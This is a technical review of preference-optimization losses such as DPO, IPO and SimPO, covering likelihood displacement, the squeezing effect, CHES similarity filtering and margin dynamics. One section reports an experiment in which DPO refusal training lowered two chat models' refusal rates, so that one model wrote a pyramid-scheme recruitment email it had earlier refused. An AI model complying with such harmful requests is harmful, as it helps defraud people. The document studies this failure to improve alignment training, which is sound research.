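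The formulas can also fail for large steps, because they leave out terms that grow with the square of the step size, and a larger weight makes the step larger. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the fall in preferred responses' probability to directions of high curvature, where the gradient changes quickly and lowering a response's probability makes the model's errors grow rapidly. Most developers also train with a variant of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each parameter's update separately, so the step is not exactly parallel to $g_+ - g_-$.

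### The disentanglement band

If margin terms only rescale the step, preventing the fall requires changing the balance between the upward and downward pushes. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, work out how much the balance has to change. They write the step for any loss on a pair as

$$w_+\, g_+ - w_-\, g_-.$$

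The model and the data determine the two gradients, and the loss determines the two weights. The table gives the weights for five losses. In it, $\delta$ is the raw margin, $z$ is SimPO's reward gap, and $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the log-ratios of the two responses' probabilities to their reference values.

| Loss | Weight on the chosen response, $w_+$ | Weight on the rejected response, $w_-$ |
|---|---|---|
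| DPO | $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | the same |
| IPO | $2\left(\frac{1}{2\tau} - m\right)$ | the same |
| SimPO | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y^+\rvert}\sigma(\gamma - z)$ | $\frac{\beta}{\lvert y^-\rvert}\sigma(\gamma - z)$ |
| Contrastive preference optimization | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\delta) + \lambda$ | $\beta\sigma(-\beta\delta)$ |
| DIL-BCE | $\sigma(-\ell_+)$ | $\sigma(\ell_-)$ |

Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the gradients, which Chen and colleagues found to be typically positive. Putting the two weights into the formulas for a small step shows that the chosen response does not fall and the rejected response does not rise if

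$$\rho\,\frac{|g_-|}{|g_+|} \;\le\; \frac{w_+}{w_-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{|g_-|}{|g_+|}.$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely below the band and more likely above it. The band is $2|\log \rho|$ wide on a logarithmic scale, so it shrinks to a point as the gradients become parallel.

For the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1.2, 0.5)$, the cosine is 0.92 and the band runs from 1.2 to 1.41. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, and no margin term can change it. Contrastive preference optimization raises the ratio by adding a constant to the chosen response's weight, but it can raise it too far. In experiments by Chen and colleagues on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO and IPO often lowered the probabilities of both responses, while contrastive preference optimization could drift toward raising both.

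DIL-BCE, a loss that judges each response separately against the reference model, is partly self-correcting. Its ratio also starts at 1, so its first step has the same direction as DPO's. If the log-probabilities of both responses then fall by $a$ nats, the formulas in the table give a ratio of $e^a$. With the example gradients, a fall of about 0.2 nats brings the ratio into the band. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Chen and colleagues found that DIL-BCE stayed within the band after a short initial period, and the rejected response became less likely without making the chosen one less likely too. A separate term for each response does not guarantee this, since direct density ratio optimization (DDRO) also has one and left the band on the Pythia model.

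### Reward calibration

The middle of the band, on a logarithmic scale, is $|g_-|/|g_+|$. This point leaves the most room for random variation between batches, and it can be calculated from the lengths of the gradients without knowing the angle between them. Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, moves the ratio of the two weights to this point by multiplying the chosen response's weight by a factor and dividing the rejected response's weight by the same factor. This changes the loss's gradient but not its value.

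For the example gradients, the factor is $\sqrt{1.3}$, or 1.14. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by 0.09 per step and the rejected response's falls by 0.11. For every 10 nats the margin grows, the chosen response now gains 4.3 nats, whereas before it lost 6.9. In this example, calibration therefore makes the chosen response more likely instead of less, but it slows the margin's growth from 0.29 to 0.20 per step.

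Computing full gradients for both responses separately would take a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues measure gradient lengths only in the output layer or the last trainable layers. They also smooth the ratios with a running average over past steps. Training time on Mistral rises only from about 11 to 11.4 hours, but the method corrects the average imbalance rather than each pair's own.

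They trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 |
| Mistral-7B, DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.52 | 45.78 |
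| Qwen2.5-7B, DIL-BCE | 43.72 | 45.05 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral seems more likely to come from a mistake in the evaluation than from a real difference. Without calibration, that model scored 22.7% on ARC, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, so it did no better than guessing. Yet it scored 37.6% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, as high as the undamaged models, which would be unlikely if its text had collapsed. Its scores on ARC and two other tests also match those of the failed DDRO model to the second decimal, although the DDRO model solved no math problems.

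The other results suggest a modest benefit. Every other Mistral run, calibrated or not, averaged between 35.8 and 36.5, so these benchmarks barely distinguish the losses. On Pythia-2.8B, calibration raised DPO's ARC score from 34.0% to 37.1%, but its effects on other tests were mixed across losses. The clearest evidence about answer quality comes from AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge. Calibrated DPO on Pythia-2.8B had a length-controlled win rate of 70.6% against its baseline. The rate was 51.4% for DIL-BCE, which had little displacement to correct.

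### The squeezing effect

The gradient condition predicts when both responses lose probability, but not which text gains it. Ren and Sutherland's answer is the squeezing effect: pushing down a response that is already unlikely moves probability to whatever the model considers most likely. They prove it for a simple classifier whose last step is a softmax, the function that language models use to turn a score for each token, called a logit, into a probability:

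$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A gradient step of size $s$ that makes token $y$ less likely changes the logits as follows:

$$z_y \to z_y - s(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \to z_i + s\,p_i \;\text{ for every other token } i.$$

Pushing down one token raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows an example with four tokens that start at probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%. It gives their probabilities after a step of size 1 that pushes down either the least likely token or the most likely one.

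| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15.0% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D takes only 0.8 percentage points from D, but 8.2 points from B and C, which the step did not target. All of this probability goes to A. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* explains that when D has almost no probability left, the most efficient way to shrink its share further is to enlarge the denominator of the softmax, and raising the largest logit does that fastest. When the step pushes down A instead, the probability A loses is spread over all the other tokens.

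Ren and Sutherland prove that the targeted token always loses probability and the most likely other token always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability, and they lose more when the distribution is more concentrated and the targeted token is less likely. In a demonstration with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The top class gained probability, and even fairly likely classes lost a lot.

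This matters for wide margins because the push on a token does not fade as the token becomes less likely. Even when D's probability is close to zero, each step of the same size lowers its logit by nearly $s$ and raises A's by almost as much. In DPO, the steps shrink only because the pair's weight falls. An auxiliary margin term or a high target keeps that weight up after the margin has grown, often when the rejected response is already very unlikely, which is when the squeezing should be strongest.

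The example leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If the chosen token is B and the rejected one is D, and both follow exactly the same text, B's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the effects on A and C cancel. B's probability rises from 15% to 33%, while A's drops to 64%. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation. But after the first token where the two responses differ, the upward and downward pushes apply in different contexts, and how much they interfere depends partly on how similar the model's internal representations of those contexts are.

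*SPS* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where lowering the probability of low-reward answers makes a model's output more concentrated and less varied.

### Training curves

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probabilities of several kinds of responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses typically became more likely at first and then less likely, while the log-probabilities of the rejected responses fell faster. ChatGPT's paraphrases of both also became less likely, as did unrelated sentences.

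To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight passes through the data, faster than the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen during supervised fine-tuning, when it went from −130 to −90. The most likely token at a position can change during training, so the measurement shows that the top token's probability rose, not that the same token stayed on top. Meanwhile, the actual tokens of the chosen responses became less likely. The squeezing effect predicts this combination.

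More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the chosen response's probability fall faster during DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, because longer fine-tuning on chosen responses concentrates the distribution and leaves rejected responses less likely. It also fits the gradient condition, because such fine-tuning reduces the norm of the chosen response's gradient.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) repeated the measurement with other models. The table shows the changes in log-probability, in nats, after DPO on Anthropic HH, and how much the chosen response's log-probability fell per nat of added margin.

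| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Cost per nat of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 0.82 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 1.48 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.07 |

On Pythia, the log-probability of the most likely response rose by 5.85 nats. On LLaMA, the log-probability of the chosen responses hardly changed on Anthropic HH and rose by 1.13 nats on UltraFeedback. Mouiche and Bahi conclude that a model's size alone does not determine how much squeezing occurs. But LLaMA's margin on Anthropic HH widened by less than 1 nat, so that run is weak evidence of what would happen at the margins the other models reached.

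### Testing the explanation

If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely responses, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning. The probabilities of all the responses they tracked then fell more slowly during DPO, and the probability of the model's most likely tokens rose more slowly. They also compared the modified model's answers to about 1,000 test prompts with those of a normally trained model. Before DPO, the modified model won 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. They left degenerate answers out of the comparison and report that the modified model produced fewer of them.

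The remedy worked less well for Mouiche and Bahi. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats with the remedy and 11.9 without it. For unrelated responses, it fell by 20.3 nats instead of 27.6, so the remedy did reduce some of the squeezing.

Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the downward push on the rejected response during DPO itself. They multiply its log-ratio in the loss by a gate that falls from 1 toward 0 as the response's typical token probability drops below about 0.1. On Pythia-410M with Anthropic HH, the log-probability of chosen responses then rose by 1.2 nats, and that of unrelated responses fell by only 1.4. The margin grew by 8.5 nats instead of 14.5. The log-probability of chosen responses also rose in all seven other combinations of model and dataset.

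The squeezing effect would explain this result, but so would the disentanglement band. A gate of 0.8 multiplies the rejected response's weight by 0.8, which raises the ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's from 1 to 1.25. That would be enough to bring the example gradients into the band, whether or not the rejected response was already unlikely. To separate the two explanations, one could apply a constant gate with the same average strength to every pair. If the chosen responses' probabilities rose just as much, the relative weights of the two responses would matter more than how unlikely the rejected responses are.

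## Refusal training that made models refuse less

Some pairs can do more harm than others in DPO because the direction of the update depends on the pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trace the harm to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly. In their main demonstration, from October 2024, they used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but both models ended up refusing far fewer of them than before.

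### One prompt and one-token answers

Razin and colleagues first tested a case simple enough to rule out long responses and conflicts between preference pairs as causes of a fall in the preferred response's probability. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the model answered with a single token such as Yes, No or Never. They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 of these prompts, then trained them with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt for 100 steps.

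The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over at least five runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of no, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of yes |
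| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of no, but also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

The largest fall, on Llama-3-8B, was benign because the probability moved to other tokens that give the same answer. By the end of training, lower-case "yes" and two versions of the word with a leading space had together gained about 0.97 in probability.

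Training OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never briefly caused catastrophic displacement, shifting probability toward the opposite answer. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, but by step 25, two other forms of "no" had gained nearly all the probability.

The falls in the table also overstate how much the chosen token lost over the whole run, because it had often become more likely before it fell. On Llama-3-8B, the probability of Yes rose by 0.53 in the first five steps. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. If displacement is defined by comparing the model before and after training, it occurred in at most two settings: No over Never on OLMo-1B and Yes over No on Llama-3-8B.

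The chosen token's probability also fell at some point in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so that step was not the cause. The shape of DPO's loss was not the cause either, since the probability also fell with IPO. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.88 to 0.01, and that of Yes had risen by 0.50 by step 25. In the other five IPO settings, the chosen token's probability fell by 0.25 or less.

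### How the opposite answer can gain

The explanation lies in how a language model turns its internal state into probabilities. From the text so far, the network computes a vector $h$, called the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product $W_z \cdot h$.

A DPO step on a pair of one-token answers moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. The logit of any token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to

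$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}).$$

The tokens that gain the most probability are those that align with the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and they may not resemble the chosen answer. "No" and "Never" both express a negative, so subtracting "Never" from "No" can cancel most of that meaning. What remains may be something "No" shares with "Yes", such as being an ordinary reply to a question.

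The table uses an invented example with two-dimensional vectors. The first coordinate stands for negative meaning and the second for how ordinary the reply is. The difference between No and Never is $(-0.2, 1)$, and the step moves $h$ by exactly this amount.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0.5) | +0.30 | 60% | 55% |
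| Never | (1.2, −0.5) | −0.74 | 10% | 3% |
| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | +0.70 | 30% | 41% |

DPO has widened the margin between "No" and "Never" by about 1 nat, as it is designed to. But "No" has become less likely because the logit of "Yes" rose more than that of "No".

In all six settings, Razin and colleagues found that the difference vector had a larger component perpendicular to the chosen token's unembedding than parallel to it. The imbalance was greatest when No was preferred over Never on Gemma-2B, where the two components had lengths of 3.14 and 0.16. Yet the chosen token's probability fell least in that setting, so the geometry explains how an opposite answer can gain probability but does not predict by how much.

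The hidden embedding has to change for any of this to happen. Ren and Sutherland's analysis of the squeezing effect keeps the embedding fixed and trains only the output layer. Razin and colleagues prove that when such a model trains on a single pair of one-token answers, the chosen token never becomes less likely, because the upward push on its probability counteracts the squeezing. They conclude that squeezing alone does not fully explain displacement.

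### A similarity score for whole responses

A longer response has a hidden embedding at every position, and Razin and colleagues treat each embedding as a parameter that training can change freely. The chosen response's log-probability then depends on inner products between embeddings. Inner products between a position in the chosen response and one in the rejected response mostly lower it, while those between two positions in the chosen response mostly raise it.

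Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token predictions. On average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined. They therefore set all of them to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = S^+ \cdot S^- - |S^+|^2, \qquad S^{\pm} = \sum_{k} h_{x,\, y^{\pm}_{<k}}.$$

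To calculate the score, one adds up the hidden embeddings of each response, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A higher score means the responses are more similar and the chosen one should lose more probability. The formula has the same form as the one-step gradient condition, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. Calculating it requires one pass through the data and no training.

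Setting the coefficients to one discards some information. A token the model predicts with near certainty has coefficients close to zero, so it should hardly matter, but it counts fully in the score.

The score also depends heavily on response length. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, the score for a chosen response of $n^+$ tokens and a rejected response of $n^-$ tokens would be $n^+(n^- - n^+)$, which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. Real embeddings differ but tend to point in similar directions. On UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products were positive for Llama-3-8B. One of the lowest-scoring pairs had a 508-token recipe as the chosen response and a 16-token fragment as the rejected one.

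A length-normalized version replaces the sums with averages:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}(y^+, y^-) = \bar{h}^+ \cdot \bar{h}^- - |\bar{h}^+|^2.$$

With identical embeddings this is zero whatever the lengths.

### Subsets of 512 pairs

To test the CHES score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank pairs from UltraFeedback and took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each subset separately.

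On every model, the higher a subset's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. On the lowest-scoring subsets, it rose. The pattern also held on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with human preferences, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Other measures of similarity were much worse at predicting displacement. Earlier work had attributed displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely on almost every subset, and the few decreases were small. Ranking by the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings was equally uninformative.

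These tests used CHES without length normalization, so response length may explain part of its success. A longer rejected response contributes more tokens to the downward push. Ranking the pairs by length difference alone would show how much the embeddings add, but Razin and colleagues compared CHES only with the two other similarity measures.

### Teaching two chat models to refuse

The safety experiment used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, with 15% held out for testing. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal always counted as better than compliance. If both responses had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one. Each model then trained on its own pairs for one pass, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness,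 that could have competed with refusing.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar.

One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original responses were brief refusals that offered help with something else. After training, the model wrote the email. Making one refusal less likely and a nearly identical one more likely resembles training on No and Never. The effects of what the two responses have in common largely cancel, so the update does little to reinforce refusal itself.

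For this experiment, Razin and colleagues chose the highest learning rate that still lowered the loss, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 50 times the rate in their tests on 512 pairs. Training at a lower rate might have reduced refusals less.

### Which pairs did the damage

Pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two compliant responses.

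Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores. They also tried adding a supervised term that rewards the chosen response's probability, and training on separate pairs in which human raters had labeled only one response a refusal. The table shows the average change, in nats, in the log-probability of the chosen responses.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
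|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO, human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering increased refusals more than the supervised term did, even though the chosen refusals still became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. With the supervised term, the chosen refusals became more likely, but the model refused less often overall than it did with filtering. The refusal rate therefore depended more on where the probability went than on how much the chosen responses lost.

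Filtering also shortened the training. The full dataset has about 370 training pairs, or 12 batches of 32, while 5% of it is about 18 pairs. If the filtered run also made a single pass with the same batch size, it had only one update. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would show how much this matters. The shorter training probably doesn't explain the whole result, since it might preserve the original refusal rate but would not obviously raise it. Training on only the pairs with two compliant responses, which made up less than 30% of the data, also still reduced refusals.

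Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept, so a developer would have to discard at least 85% of this dataset. Filtering by the judge's labels might have had much of the same effect without any embeddings, since the labels already separate pairs of two refusals from pairs with one refusal.

### The part played by the margin

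The models refused less after training with plain DPO, which has no auxiliary margin term or added target. Razin and colleagues did not test either addition, so the experiment does not show whether training for a wider margin would reduce refusals further. The loss and learning rate were the same with and without the filter, so the choice of pairs determined whether refusals fell or rose.

IPO produced a similar drop in refusals, and filtering again prevented it. IPO aims for a finite margin, but Razin and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.01, which puts the target at 50 nats. DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 has almost stopped increasing the margin by that point. IPO's target was no tighter in practice, so the result doesn't show that limiting the margin is ineffective. In the single-token experiments, larger values of $\tau$, and therefore smaller targets, left the log-probabilities almost unchanged.

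When both responses in a pair are refusals, an auxiliary margin term would only prolong DPO's existing push to widen the margin between them. Structure-aware DPO would add little to that push because the responses are so similar, but plain DPO was enough to make the models refuse less.

### Later evidence on refusals

Other attempts to teach refusal with DPO have had mixed results. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used 4,410 pairs to train small models to refuse harmful requests that look innocent and exploit a model's access to outside tools. By the strictest scoring rule, no model refused more than 25% of the attacks before training. Afterward, the best one, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about a third, so DPO can increase refusals.

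*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to make a 1-billion-parameter Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one, the training margins and preference accuracy were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The model already complied before training, so DPO did not remove existing refusals but failed to create new ones. The paper's explanation is that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas whether the model refuses depends largely on the first token it generates itself.

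In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused sensitive cultural questions more often after each stage of training, including DPO. Those questions are not unsafe requests, so this is only indirect evidence. None of these studies repeats the experiment with pairs of near-identical refusals, so the finding comes from only two small models from 2024. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

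### Challenges to the score

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to similarity between responses in different pairs. One DPO step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, but one step on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely. CHES compares only the two responses within a pair, so it would not detect similarity between pairs.

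Their single-pair result does not contradict Razin and colleagues' findings. It covers only one step, which is too short to rule out a later fall, and Razin and colleagues also often saw chosen tokens gain probability in the first few steps before losing it. Razin and colleagues' theory also allows for interference between pairs, and they derive when additional pairs make the fall larger.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, applied CHES filtering to ordinary instruction-following and found that it lowered win rates. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate was 9.4% for plain DPO, 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. The raw win rate fell from 16.8% to 13.9% and 11.9%. Calculating the CHES scores took 50 minutes, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

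The comparison is not fully controlled, because Pang and colleagues used a plain DPO model that Meng and colleagues had released instead of training one with matching settings. They also did not report refusal rates or the log-probabilities of chosen responses for these models. Still, the result suggests that the high-scoring pairs contain something useful for general training. Razin and colleagues had left open whether filtering would help in such training, where they suspected that displacement is often benign.

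*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that ambiguous pairs can be informative even if a margin-based loss handles them badly. But responses of similar quality don't necessarily have similar text. Pang and colleagues found that responses with close ratings tended to have embeddings farther apart, so filtering by ratings would remove different pairs than filtering by text similarity.

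### A shift shared by every pair

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe a more severe failure that similarity between paired responses may not predict. They mainly trained models with a loss that ranks several responses by average log-probability per token, much like SimPO without its target margin. Of 17 base models, 14 collapsed, most of them onto a single token. A Llama-2 model ranked the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost all the text it generated repeated the meaningless token "textt".

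The collapse was caused by a shift in the hidden embeddings that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses and across prompts. In the four collapsed models that Li and colleagues examined, this shift alone lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 nats per token. It changed the margin between them by less than 3 nats on average, so it had little effect on the loss. Adding the shift to a copy of the base model that had not had refusal training reproduced the collapse, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

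Li and colleagues regard likelihood displacement alone as routine. The model collapses if the lost probability concentrates on a few tokens that come to dominate its output. If the probability spreads thinly across the vocabulary, the text can get worse without collapsing. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but the model did not collapse even with three times the usual amount of training. They attribute this to the margin per token at which each loss stops having much effect, which is low for DPO at its usual settings and higher for SimPO. When they trained all the parameters of Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 base models with SimPO for three times as long as usual, both collapsed. With SimPO's official settings and a model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, the shift grew but the model did not collapse.

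## Losses that stop the margin at a finite value

For a single labeled pair, DPO never stops pushing the margin up, though the push weakens as the margin grows, and an offset only delays this weakening. IPO instead lowers the margin if it exceeds a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$. DPO's margin can also stop at a finite value if some labels contradict others, and label smoothing creates such a stopping point by design.

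### Where IPO's target comes from

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived IPO from an objective that covers several methods. The objective rewards a policy according to $\Psi(q)$, where $q$ is the probability that raters prefer its response to another, and subtracts $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as in RLHF and DPO.

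Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. If every rater prefers one response, its log-odds are infinite and outweigh any KL penalty, so the best policy gives the other response zero probability, however large the penalty's weight $\tau$ is.

IPO rewards the probability $q$ itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always affects the best policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and every rater prefers the same one. DPO's best policy always writes the preferred response, whereas IPO's writes it with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 51% when $\tau$ is 10, 62% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 0.1.

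The factor of one half in the target arises because each label enters the loss twice, once from each side. When the chosen response comes first, the target for the margin is $1/\tau$. When the rejected response comes first, the target is zero. The sum of the two squared errors is

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + m^2 = 2\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{a constant},$$

which is lowest halfway between the two targets.

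Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems without a language model. In one problem, three responses had a clear order. DPO ended up always choosing the best response at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was large.

IPO's single target strengthens the training signal for pairs whose true reward gap is small and weakens it for pairs whose gap is large, according to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025). The target also applies to the relative margin, so the policy's raw margin ends at the reference model's raw margin plus $1/(2\tau)$, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, a pair that starts at −20 nats stops at −15, where the rejected response is still about three million times more likely than the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization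 with Importance Sampling* observes that IPO also shares DPO's ambiguity, so the chosen response can become less likely as the margin approaches the target.

Fan and colleagues brought a finite target to SimPO-style training. Their loss measures the distance between a pair's reward gap and an optimal margin.

### An equation for one pair

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derive how the margin changes over time under each loss. They consider a model with only two possible responses and a separate logit for each. A gradient step on the DPO loss raises the chosen response's logit and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, in proportion to the pair's weight. For very small steps, and with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the margin follows

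$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \frac{\beta}{1 + e^{\beta m}}.$$

Substituting $u = e^{\beta m}$ makes the equation solvable. Starting from a margin of zero, the solution is

$$u + \log u = \beta^2 t + 1.$$

After long training, $\log u$ is negligible compared with $u$, so $m \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\beta^2 t)$. The margin grows logarithmically with training time and has no upper limit. With $\beta = 0.1$, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 23 nats to the margin.

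For IPO, Xu and colleagues multiply the loss by $\tau^2$, which changes its speed but not its target. The push is then proportional to the distance that remains, and the margin approaches the target exponentially:

$$m(t) = \frac{1}{2\tau}\left(1 - e^{-2\tau^2 t}\right).$$

Now suppose that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are flipped. Correct labels push the margin up and flipped ones push it down, so DPO's average push becomes

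$$(1-\epsilon)\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) - \epsilon\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta m) = \beta\,\big[(1-\epsilon) - \sigma(\beta m)\big].$$

The push is zero when $\sigma(\beta m) = 1 - \epsilon$, which means that the policy's implied preference rate matches the share of correct labels. This happens at

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

With any amount of noise, DPO therefore stops the margin at a finite value. IPO does this even without noise, and noise lowers the value to $(1-2\epsilon)/(2\tau)$. The table shows the margins, in nats, that these equations give when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1.

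| Training time | DPO | DPO, 5% of labels flipped | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 29.3 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |

The noise result assumes that every pair appears in training with both correct and flipped labels, in these proportions. In most datasets, each pair appears with only one label, right or wrong. A model flexible enough to memorize every label could keep widening each pair's margin in the direction of its label. Noise stops the margins from growing only to the extent that the pairs influence one another through shared parameters.

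The equation also cannot describe likelihood displacement, because in a model with only two responses, any probability the rejected one loses must go to the chosen one.

### Measured margins

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions mainly on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 500 math problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and set both $\beta$ and $\tau$ to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, DPO's margin had reached 1,540 nats, while IPO's fluctuated around 5, as predicted.

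They then flipped some of the labels. The table compares DPO's final margins, in nats, with the formula.

| Flipped labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured margin | 1,041 | 114 | 97 | 64 |
| Formula with $\beta = 0.1$ | no limit | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Formula with fitted constant | no limit | 130 | 97 | 61 |

The original formula predicts margins in the right order but about four times too small, so Xu and colleagues replaced $\beta$ with $\beta/4.4$. They fitted the 4.4 to the training run without flipped labels and kept it for the noisy runs, so the good match in the last row does test the formula's shape. However, they cannot yet predict the constant, and it was about 1.9 with a larger dataset.

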